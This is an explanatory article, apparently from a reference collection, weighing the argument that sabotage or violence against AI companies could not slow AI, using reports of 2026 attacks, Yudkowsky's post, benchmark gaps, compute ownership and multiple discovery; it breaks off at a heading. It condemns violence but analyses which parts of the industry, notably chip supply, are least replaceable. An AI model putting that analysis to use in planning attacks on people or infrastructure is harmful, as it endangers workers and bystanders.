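# Would Sabotage Slow AI? Redundancy of Researchers, Computing Power and Knowledge

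## What is the argument that sabotage cannot stop AI?

The futility argument is the claim that attacks on the companies and people who build artificial intelligence would not stop its development, because others would carry on the work. Many people who make this argument want AI development to stop because they think AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Critics have often told them that anyone who sincerely believed this would turn to violence, and the futility argument is one reply. Its proponents accept the danger but deny that violence would reduce it. The fullest statement of the argument is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who has warned about this danger for more than two decades.

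That post was prompted by an attack on 10 April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Two days later, two people allegedly shot at the same house, though it is unclear whether they were targeting Altman, according to Fortune (2026). In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing in the firebombing case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A few days before the firebombing, someone had shot at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis, reportedly because of a planned data centre, a building full of the computers that run AI. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, considers these cases alongside a run of sabotage by anarchist cells in Europe and finds no coordinated campaign, mostly lone actors and small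 groups far apart. He adds that nobody has yet compiled a comprehensive database of such attacks. Threats continued through the year. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) described a rise in violent threats against AI companies, and Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, found that local officials faced threats too. Some threats were probably not serious. In December South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told the chatbot Claude, apparently in jest, that he would blow up its maker's headquarters, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). By October McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think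 tank, had examined the record of anti-AI violence alongside the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

The motives in these cases differ a good deal. The futility argument addresses people who are trying to change when superhuman AI arrives anywhere on Earth. Someone angry about a local data centre, or about the military uses of AI, is not trying to do that.

### What it takes to build frontier AI

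Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. Engineers train these models rather than writing them line by line. Yudkowsky explains that they write a relatively small program, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model can hold a conversation.

Training a frontier model takes researchers, compute, knowledge and a great deal of money. Researchers design the program and run the experiments that improve it. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and analysts often count it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Some of the knowledge is in published papers and in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Some is tacit, meaning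 skill that people learn through practice and contact with experts and that written documents do not fully convey. Investors, customers and governments supply the money.

Redundancy means that several people, organisations or machines can do the same job, so losing one does not stop the work. Airliners have more than one engine for this reason. An AI company has redundancy if a deputy can take over from the chief executive, or if one group of machines can take over work from another. The industry has redundancy if a rival can reach the same capability even when the company that suffered the loss never recovers.

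Delay here means the extra time until *anyone* reaches a given level of AI capability, not the time that the damaged developer loses. Suppose that company A would reach some capability in 24 months and company B in 27, and that A then loses a year. A will now arrive at month 36, but B will still arrive at month 27, so A's twelve-month loss delays the capability by only three months. Any figure for delay therefore depends on what would have happened without the loss, which nobody can observe directly.

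### The premises

Set out in steps, the futility argument runs as follows.

1. Many developers, in several countries, pursue the same goal.
2. Each of them can replace the people and machines that it loses.
3. Many people know the methods for building frontier AI, so the knowledge survives the loss of any one person or company.
4. Customers would still want AI after an attack, and states would still want it too.
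5. So the loss of one person, company or building barely moves the date at which anyone reaches a given capability.

The argument can hold even if premise 2 is false of one company, which loses its best people and never finds others as good. Rivals with comparable methods and machines can still do the work, and the delay is roughly how far the runner-up was behind the leader. Premise 3 is harder to do without. If only a handful of people understand how to do the work, having many companies offers little protection, because most of them could not take over. Without premise 4, companies could replace what they lost but would have no motive to pay for it.

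Every premise is also a matter of degree. An industry with three capable developers has some redundancy, but one with thirty has more, and the word "barely" in the conclusion is not quantified. Most of the disagreement should be about degree, since few people think that AI development depends on a single person or that every part of it could be replaced overnight.

The conclusion applies only to one loss at a time. A war between major powers might leave no developer able to continue, but the lone attackers and small cells that the argument is meant to dissuade could not do that.

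### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than any human, would be as deadly to people on the other side of the planet as to its makers' neighbours. Driving an AI company out of one city therefore protects nobody in that city. By contrast, campaigners who prevent one coal-fired power plant keep some carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, so their results grow roughly in line with their effort. Stopping some AI developers brings no such partial benefit, in his view, because a single developer anywhere is enough to cause the disaster.

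He concludes that impeding one executive, one researcher or one company "does not change where AI is heading". Of Altman he writes, "If anything happened to him, AI would go on." In his view, if the head of Google DeepMind changed his mind and tried to close the laboratory, Google would fire and replace him, and if Google's founders shut down all of its AI research, the researchers would leave for other companies.

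He points out that AI companies already want more AI chips than the market can supply. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its share of the chips, and the chip makers would still sell everything they made. The number of companies does not limit progress, so losing one would not slow it much.

He compares discovery to a puzzle that many people are working on for money and fame. He thinks that if the person about to find the next piece died in an accident, somebody else would find a different piece "a few months later". He notes that AI researchers use the same reasoning to excuse themselves, saying that others would take their places if they resigned. He thinks they are right that they would be replaced, whether or not that excuses them.

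If 5% of AI research shut down today, Yudkowsky writes, humanity would meet the same end "after slightly more time", and the extra time would be less than 5%. This is because some steps in research have to wait for earlier ones. A team cannot interpret an experiment before it has finished, and adding people does not make a training run end sooner. Doubling the number of researchers therefore less than doubles the pace, and removing a twentieth of them slows it by less than a twentieth. Yudkowsky cites the old joke that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. The direction of the effect is plausible, but he gives no measurement of its size. His figure of "a few months" is also an estimate, with no case or data set behind it.

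He also draws indirect evidence from some accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible), who had been taunting AI's opponents for not resorting to violence. He reasons that they would be afraid to provoke violence if they expected it to hurt AI progress more than it helped their side politically. This is weak evidence about the industry, because a taunt shows at most what the person taunting believes, and people who post taunts on social media usually haven't studied how quickly a laboratory can replace its staff.

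### A shorter version, and an objection to it

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the April attacks, also argues that violence is unlikely to stop AI development. The field spans several continents, employs thousands of researchers and commands trillions in resources, so attacks on individuals would probably just move talent and capital to safer places. Intimidation is also unlikely to deter states, which see leadership in AI as a matter of survival, or investors, who see AI as the next great transformation.

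The remark about intimidation addresses a possibility that Yudkowsky's account omits. His examples are a change of heart, a ruinous government and a fatal accident, none of which would frighten the people who remain, whereas an attack might. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post guessed that an attacker could be counting on that fear, on the theory that people who want money and prestige do not want to be in danger. *Rejecting Violence* predicts instead that leaders who feared for their lives would hurry, hoping that technological superiority would make them safe. Both predictions are conjectures about psychology, presented without evidence.

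Sixteen of the shorter post's eighteen points describe drawbacks of violence other than futility, nearly all of them ways it would backfire: the public would dismiss every safety concern as extremism, laboratories would shut out external auditors, and China would stop talking to anyone associated with the movement. Backfire and futility are separate claims. An attack could cause some delay and still leave the world worse protected by discrediting the people asking for laws. Yudkowsky also argues that violence would backfire, citing statistics that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often. One commenter objected that successful violent movements hide their violence afterwards and that researchers hesitate to publish findings that favour violence. Another, who had reviewed the literature on protests, gave an 80% probability that violent protests do not work, but only 40% that they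 backfire.

The most important objection to the futility argument appears in a comment under *Rejecting Violence*. The commenter, who also condemned violence, asked why the post assumed attackers would target researchers and didn't discuss physical infrastructure. The objection is logically fair, because premise 2 combines two claims that need different evidence. A company replaces people by hiring, promoting and teaching, but it replaces machines and buildings by ordering, manufacturing and constructing them. Evidence about how laboratories cope when a scientist leaves therefore can't show how long an industry takes to rebuild, or the reverse. Yudkowsky's version partly answers the objection, since he also discusses data centres and observes that an attack on one would leave all the others running. But this relies on premise 1, which concerns the number of developers and sites, and doesn't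 show how well any one of them could replace what it had lost.

A second comment under the same post argues that people who support terrorism will not come forward to correct a post against it, so its mistakes go unchallenged while its conclusions spread. The post's author conceded the point. The author replied that two AI systems had checked the text for errors and that one had suggested setting out the best case for the other side, which the author declined to do for fear of being quoted out of context. That caution is understandable, but it leaves readers with an argument that people who agree with it have refined and few people have seriously tested.

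### Cannot stop, or cannot usefully delay?

The claim that sabotage is futile can mean either that attacks cannot stop AI or that they cannot delay it usefully.

The strong claim is much easier to defend than the claim about useful delay, even though it sounds bolder. It requires only that someone eventually finishes the work. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are nearly enough to establish that, and it would hold even if every loss delayed the industry by several years. Defending the claim about useful delay requires estimating how far one loss would move the date, then judging whether that much time would be useful.

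Yudkowsky moves between the two claims. He defends the strong one when he asks whether anyone who read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company would conclude that superintelligence would now never happen. The answer is obviously no. When he writes "a few months later" and "slightly more time", he concedes that a loss could cause some delay, but he treats the delay as worthless because the ending is the same. Whether it is worthless depends on what people would do with the extra months, and we can't determine that from how replaceable researchers are.

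His best-known analogy obscures the difference. He writes that a parent whose child has terminal cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis. A commenter who agreed with his conclusion replied that this misdescribes how an attacker thinks. Killing puppies has no effect on cancer, whereas the head of an AI company plainly has some influence on how fast AI develops. If the futility argument is right, the attacker overestimates how much of that influence remains once everyone else has adjusted. The size of that remaining influence is an empirical question, and choosing an analogy in which the effect is zero assumes the answer.

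Killing or maiming people for the work they do is wrong whether or not it slows the work, and so is endangering the families, guards and neighbours nearby. Yudkowsky rests his public case on futility because some readers would find an appeal to his own side's good morals unconvincing, and the argument that violence would not work answers them as well. Instead of private violence, he favours law, in the form of an international treaty. Evidence that the loss of a person or a building had once set a programme back by years would weaken the futility argument but not the moral one.

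## How many developers could carry on, and who holds the computing power?

The futility argument begins with the claim that many developers pursue the same goal. In late 2026, seven companies, five American and two Chinese, have models at or near the frontier. Whether seven is "many" depends on how far a company can trail the leader and still count as able to carry on, and on whether the seven could still get enough chips.

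The count relies mainly on Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into a single score, the Intelligence Index. The latest version of the index combines nine sets of tests, which cover knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company revises the tests often, so a model's score can fall by ten points or more without any change in the model.

### The developers near the frontier

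At the start of June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model that scored above 50. By mid-July six companies had, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and the top three models came from three different companies and were within three points of each other. On 4 September, after a revision of the tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the same six companies highest and Google seventh.

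| Developer | Country | Best score, mid-July 2026 | Rank, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 60 | 1 |
| OpenAI | United States | 59 | 2 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 57 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | 54 | 4 |
| Meta | United States | 51 | 3 |
| Z.AI | China | 51 | 6 |
| Google | United States | 50 or below | 7 |

Three companies held or shared first place in less than three months that autumn. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led at the start of September. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with it at 53 points on the revised tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on 22 September, according to Artificial Analysis' list of announcements, *Articles* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it, and Anthropic regained the lead in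 November with Claude Fable 5.2.

Google's return surprised people who follow the industry closely. At the beginning of September its best model ranked tenth on the index and its flagship was months late, as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported. Before Gemini 4 came out, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* called Google DeepMind "no longer a frontier lab" and put its odds of leading again at zero, citing departures from its research teams and poor allocation of its compute. That forecast proved wrong within months, when Google took first place in October. This suggests that a ranking on a given day undercounts the companies with enough chips, money and experienced engineers to take over. Google's return doesn't prove that a laboratory recovers quickly from losing staff, since much of the work on Gemini 4 had probably been done before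 those people left.

There is reason not to make too much of the number seven, because it is recent and may not last. Artificial Analysis points out that for most of the period since late 2022, only one or two companies at a time held the frontier.

The other is that the seven companies are in only two countries. When the French company Mistral released its Large 4 model in October, Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists its index score as 26. A Google launch slide, described on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, gives 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 61 for its successor, Gemini 4 Neon. These scores may come from different versions of the index, but a revision is unlikely to explain why Mistral's score is less than half of Google's. If every American and Chinese developer stopped, developers elsewhere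 would have to improve their models a lot to match the current best.

### How test scores become months

Knowing how many months a rival trails by helps in judging whether it could carry on, because a three-point lead on an index means little by itself. The best-known estimates of the lag in months come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

Epoch AI starts with its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark (a standard test for AI models) together with the capability of each AI model, so researchers can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, but for reference, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

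The capability gap, expressed in months, is the time since the frontier stood where the best open-weight model stands now. *O(t)* is the score of the best open-weight model available on date *t*, and *F(s)* is the best score that any model had reached by an earlier date *s*. The gap on date *t* is *t − s*, where *s* is the last date on which *F(s)* was no higher than *O(t)*.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with an ECI score of 151.6. The best closed models of early autumn 2025 had scored about 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 153 on 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. The gap then grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Epoch AI averages it over a whole period instead of quoting the gap at a release.

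The scores are uncertain, though. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with the ranges of models released well after Gemini 3 Pro. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the model scores higher than that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that rule, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

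This rule favors the trailing models, because it counts a model as equal to an old leader even if it loses to that leader nine times out of ten. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap grew from four months to six. The average gap in points, 8, suggests an even longer lag. It is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

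Epoch AI used a slightly different rule for China, treating two models as equal if they score within one point of each other. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it reached fourteen in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese gap and the open-weight gap largely measure the same companies.

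### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's backward-looking rule gives a much smaller gap when applied to the other index, the Intelligence Index. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 57 on 16 July 2026. The best score on that version of the index had been 56 until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so by this rule the leading Chinese developer was a little over five weeks behind.

The two estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI, five weeks and seven months, cannot both be right unless the gap shrank enormously in half a year. Some of the difference is probably real progress, and some comes from comparing a single good day with a three-year average, but much of it comes from the choice of tests.

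The gap between two models on Artificial Analysis' index grew from 8 points to 13 after the company revised its tests, although neither model had changed. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51. On the revised index in September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, judging by the 6-point improvement that Artificial Analysis credited to its successor, and GLM-5.2 scored 34, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*.

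The revision in early September replaced a science exam that the best models had nearly mastered with longer, more realistic work. Artificial Analysis explained that it also doubled the weight of private tests, whose questions or answers developers cannot see, to 40% of the total. Both changes should widen the gaps between models' scores. An exam that every model passes cannot separate a very good model from a good one, and training towards a public test, deliberately or not, can raise a model's score without making it much more useful. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed models do, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

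Unreleased models are another reason to think the true gap is larger than the published one. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and the indices can only rank those that outsiders can test. A company that appears to be two months ahead might actually be six months ahead.

On the other hand, the frontier has been moving faster, so a given number of points now represents fewer months. The best ECI score was about 159 in spring 2026 and has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second of 162 models when it came out in February and now ranks 42nd of 248. This drop shows how soon the industry as a whole passes a given level, but not how many rivals have passed it, because many of the models ranked higher come from the same few companies.

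It is fair to say that the best open-weight and Chinese developers trail the leader by several months. Four months is near the optimistic end, and eight is quite possible. The runner-up is much closer, often only weeks behind. These short gaps are good evidence that many developers pursue the same goal, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a leader disappeared, because the followers may have kept up partly by learning from the leaders.

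### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were still being installed, so the number in use was about 16 million if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the beginning of 2024. The estimate misses some owners, and it measures compute in H100-equivalents, a rough unit that compares chips by their top speed on one kind of arithmetic rather than by how well they do a particular job. Even so, the trend toward concentrated ownership is clear enough.

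However, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which have many other customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which was 10% to 15% of the total running worldwide, depending on how long chips take to install. Anthropic had a million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three used 20% to 30% of the total.

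Google and Meta are harder to assess because they also use their chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. If about half of their compute goes to their frontier laboratories, which is only a first guess, that adds another 15%. Together, the five best-equipped frontier developers therefore probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

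This matters to the futility argument partly because the leading laboratories hold less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest trains and runs smaller developers' models, processes images and speech, and ranks social media posts. Some of it could move to frontier work for a high enough price.

Second, if a developer that rents its compute collapsed, the owners would still have the chips and would look for another tenant. Yudkowsky's claim that rivals would take over a ruined company's share of the chips fits this arrangement well. In a milder case, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent more than 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

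New supply is also much larger than any one company's holdings. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, the industry added about 13 million that year, or more than a million a month. At the end of the year, OpenAI was using less computing power in total than the industry had been adding every two months.

Customers had ordered those additions in advance, so they were not spare. Supply was tight enough that the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in 2026. A developer that lost machines would have to outbid another company for new ones, and the shortage would pass to whoever could least afford the price. That is probably not a frontier developer, so frontier work might hardly be affected. But the total amount of computing power would still fall, whereas the collapse of a developer would leave it unchanged.

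The industry's redundancy may also be shrinking. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled every year while the world's has tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five, leaving little for anyone else. Losing either company would then free a vast number of chips, but few rivals would have the staff to use them. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, but it means that figures from the end of 2025 may overstate how much redundancy the industry will have in a few years.

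Companies have already promised most of the money for the expansion. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. By late October the five large cloud companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), although that total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. Commitments on this scale make investors unlikely to withdraw after a setback at one company, but they still could. AI spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that this spending will keep growing quickly after 2026.

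### How a training run survives broken machines

Engineers also build redundancy into individual training runs, to cope with ordinary hardware failures rather than sabotage. Training a large model can keep thousands of chips busy for months. The chips work in step, each waiting for results from the others, so one failure usually stops the whole run. With that many chips, something fails nearly every day.

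The remedy is to save checkpoints regularly. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters and whatever else the program needs to resume, such as its place in the training data. When a machine fails, the software swaps in a spare, loads the latest checkpoint on every machine and carries on from there, so the run loses only the work done since that checkpoint. If the software saves one every *T* minutes and failures come at random, a failure sets the run back by *T*/2 minutes on average, plus the time to restart. With a checkpoint every half hour, that is fifteen minutes plus the restart. Saving more often would lose less work, but saving also takes time, so engineers look for a balance.

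*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed figures for one such run, in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Over 54 days, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the machines spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

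That run is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but developers still treat broken hardware as routine. The example is limited evidence for the futility argument, because these were mostly faults in individual machines among thousands, and the rest of the system could take over. A checkpoint saves a run's progress, but the developer still needs machines to continue the run and depends on the chip market for them.

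### Chips are less replaceable than developers

Chips are the hardest part of AI to replace. A handful of companies design nearly all of the world's AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture the most advanced ones. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, whereas rivals can overtake each other in AI models within weeks, as they did in autumn 2026.

The seven frontier developers are therefore only partly independent. They compete with each other, employ different people and train different models, but they rely on overlapping suppliers, so a failure at one supplier could disrupt several developers at once.

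AI development would not necessarily stop if the supply of new chips were interrupted, because the chips already installed would keep working. Epoch AI does not expect progress to halt suddenly if growth in compute slows for ordinary economic reasons, since companies can still do research and train new models with the compute they have. But it also regards growth in compute as the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. A long interruption would presumably slow all seven developers at once, so having that many would not help much.

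A developer can replace the machines it loses as long as the rest of the industry is healthy and the supply of chips keeps growing, but not if the supply fails for everyone. Wars and trade embargoes might cause this, but the argument that sabotage is futile doesn't cover them. For the single losses it does cover, the evidence on compute mostly supports it. People who make the argument still should not say that everything can be replaced. Some of them assume the opposite when they propose an international treaty, because limits on chips are only practical if few companies can make them.

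## Can the knowledge of how to build AI be lost?

If a leading AI company failed, its rivals could rent its chips, but the chips would be little use unless the rivals also knew how to train a frontier model. Premise 3 of the futility argument is that enough people do know how. This is plainly true of anything in a published paper, but less obvious for methods that companies keep private and skills that nobody has written down.

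### Papers, code, weights and skill

Knowledge of how to build AI is safest in published papers. Anyone can download them, and nobody could erase the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, because too many people have copies. But omissions make papers less useful. Authors seldom describe failed experiments, and companies often leave out what data they used. If the leading researchers stop publishing, the public literature will slowly go out of date.

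Code is more exact than a paper and just as easy to copy. Much of the software for training models is public, including PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers use, but companies keep a lot of their code on their own servers. Code also needs maintenance, because new chips and new versions of other software break old programs. If everyone who understood a program has left, repairing it can take longer than writing a new one.

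A copy of an open-weight model's weights (its parameters) works as well as the original, and the developer cannot recall it. People who have the weights can train the model further or use its answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. But they cannot work out from the weights what data and sequence of steps produced them. Released weights also fall further behind as newer models come out, and the best open-weight models already trail the most advanced models by several months.

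Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together. The classic demonstration is sociologist Harry Collins's 1974 study of British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and all those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

Training a large model involves skill of this kind too. Zhang and colleagues (2022) described how Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. The training became unstable several times, and engineers had to judge when to return to an earlier checkpoint and which settings to change. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Meta also published the team's logbook, so engineers can write down some of this knowledge, but reading it teaches much less than training a model does.

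Tacit knowledge disappears when people stop practising it or leave without having taught anyone. When a company closes, its staff usually take most of what they know to their next employers, but they lose the abilities they had only as a team.

### Are discoveries bound to happen?

Even if some knowledge disappeared, other people might rediscover it. The theory of multiple discovery holds that they usually would, and soon. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gives the best-known examples: Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Darwin and Wallace with natural selection, and Bell and Gray with the telephone.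 They made the same discoveries because they had read the same books, had similar instruments and were working on the problems that everyone in their field thought important.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that even discoveries with one known discoverer are often multiple discoveries that publication cut short, because scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them abandon the work and leave no trace of it. He and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, 85 of which involved three or more discoverers. He also pointed out that scholars had independently come up with the theory of multiple discovery itself many times over more than a century.

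Merton's argument about abandoned work is plausible but hard to test, because missing evidence counts as support for it. A list of 148 multiples also does not show what share of all inventions were multiples, because nobody knows the total number of inventions. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics of the theory also point to singletons, discoveries that only one person ever made.

The most important objection here is that the lists count partial overlaps as identical discoveries. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, made this point in 1959 about the conservation of energy, which historians had credited to a dozen people. Kuhn found that each had discovered some of the pieces from which others soon assembled the theory, but not all the same ones. Similarly, several inventors made light bulbs, but Edison's had a high-resistance filament, which suited a power network better than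 most earlier designs did.

The futility argument requires only that the second discovery would have let everyone else carry on, not that it be identical to the first. A rather different lamp might have done that. Timing matters more than similarity. The law relating the pressure of a gas to its volume is named after both Robert Boyle, who published it in 1662, and Edme Mariotte, who published it more than a decade later. Historians can reasonably call that a multiple discovery, but a decade would be an enormous delay in AI.

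### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results, and that o1 did better both with more of this training and with more time to reason. It did not publish the details of its method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

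On 20 November, ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model, which roughly matched OpenAI's preview on some mathematics tests. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the method. The same day, Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5, which it had also trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning.

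DeepSeek's method was surprisingly simple. The researchers gave an ordinary language model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program gave each answer a reward *r*. The training algorithm then computed each answer's advantage, (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. It adjusted the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With this training alone, the model's score on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then added more training, including worked examples to make the reasoning readable. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for o1.

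DeepSeek did not learn its reinforcement learning algorithm from o1, because it had published the algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. In a version of the paper later published in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web pages in their training data included text written by OpenAI's models, but denied distilling those models on purpose.

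DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that the approach worked, which every rival learned when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Before then, a company considering a large investment in reinforcement learning had to weigh it against a dozen other ideas, most of which would fail.

R1 is therefore good evidence that a rival can quickly reproduce a known success, even when the leader withholds the method. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI. DeepSeek took four months knowing that OpenAI had succeeded, and without that hint somebody would probably have needed longer. DeepSeek's earlier algorithm suggests that researchers outside OpenAI were already pursuing similar ideas, but it doesn't show whether the extra time would have been weeks or a year.

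### Two refutations on the same day

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, states the hypothesis as the claim that there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time 2 to the power *cn*. Both companies' algorithms refute this because their exponents are proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*.

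On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its models, with solutions to hundreds of open problems, as described in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model found such an algorithm the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). OpenAI's first version was unreadable, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Both companies announced their results on 26 October. By 28 October, two outside researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs. An elementary proof followed a month later, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

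This looks like a classic case of multiple discovery, and Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. Both companies had their algorithms ten days before the first announcement, so neither could have copied the other's announcement. This makes it a clearer example of independent discovery than o1 and R1.

Still, two searches with nothing in common would be unlikely to succeed on the same day after 27 years of failure. Both models had presumably learned from much the same mathematical literature. OpenAI's manuscripts may also have helped Anthropic, which could read them from 6 October. One of them gave a faster way to multiply matrices, and Anthropic's paper cites several works on tensors, the mathematical objects behind fast matrix multiplication. This evidence is only circumstantial, because most of the research on tensors is much older. The most likely explanation is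 that both companies had recently built models good enough to find the algorithm using literature that had been available for years.

A dispute the month before suggests that such a pair can be much less independent. In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with a colleague, said OpenAI's researchers had told him they started only in the previous week, after hearing rumours that Anthropic was about to announce a solution (Fortune, 2026). He also said their model had used his approach. OpenAI denied all the allegations (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). If Buckmaster's account is right, a rumour spurred OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, much as the o1 announcement spurred work on reasoning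 models.

Two discoverers can also depend on one tool. Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system proved the same result using the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Without the model, perhaps neither team would have had a proof, so counting independent teams may overstate the redundancy. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are better evidence of redundancy because they came from two models trained by different companies.

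None of these theorems is a method for building AI, and they bear on the futility argument indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew how to train a model that could do this, and neither had published how. Losing either company in early October would have delayed the refutation by at most a few days.

### Could AI be "uninvented"?

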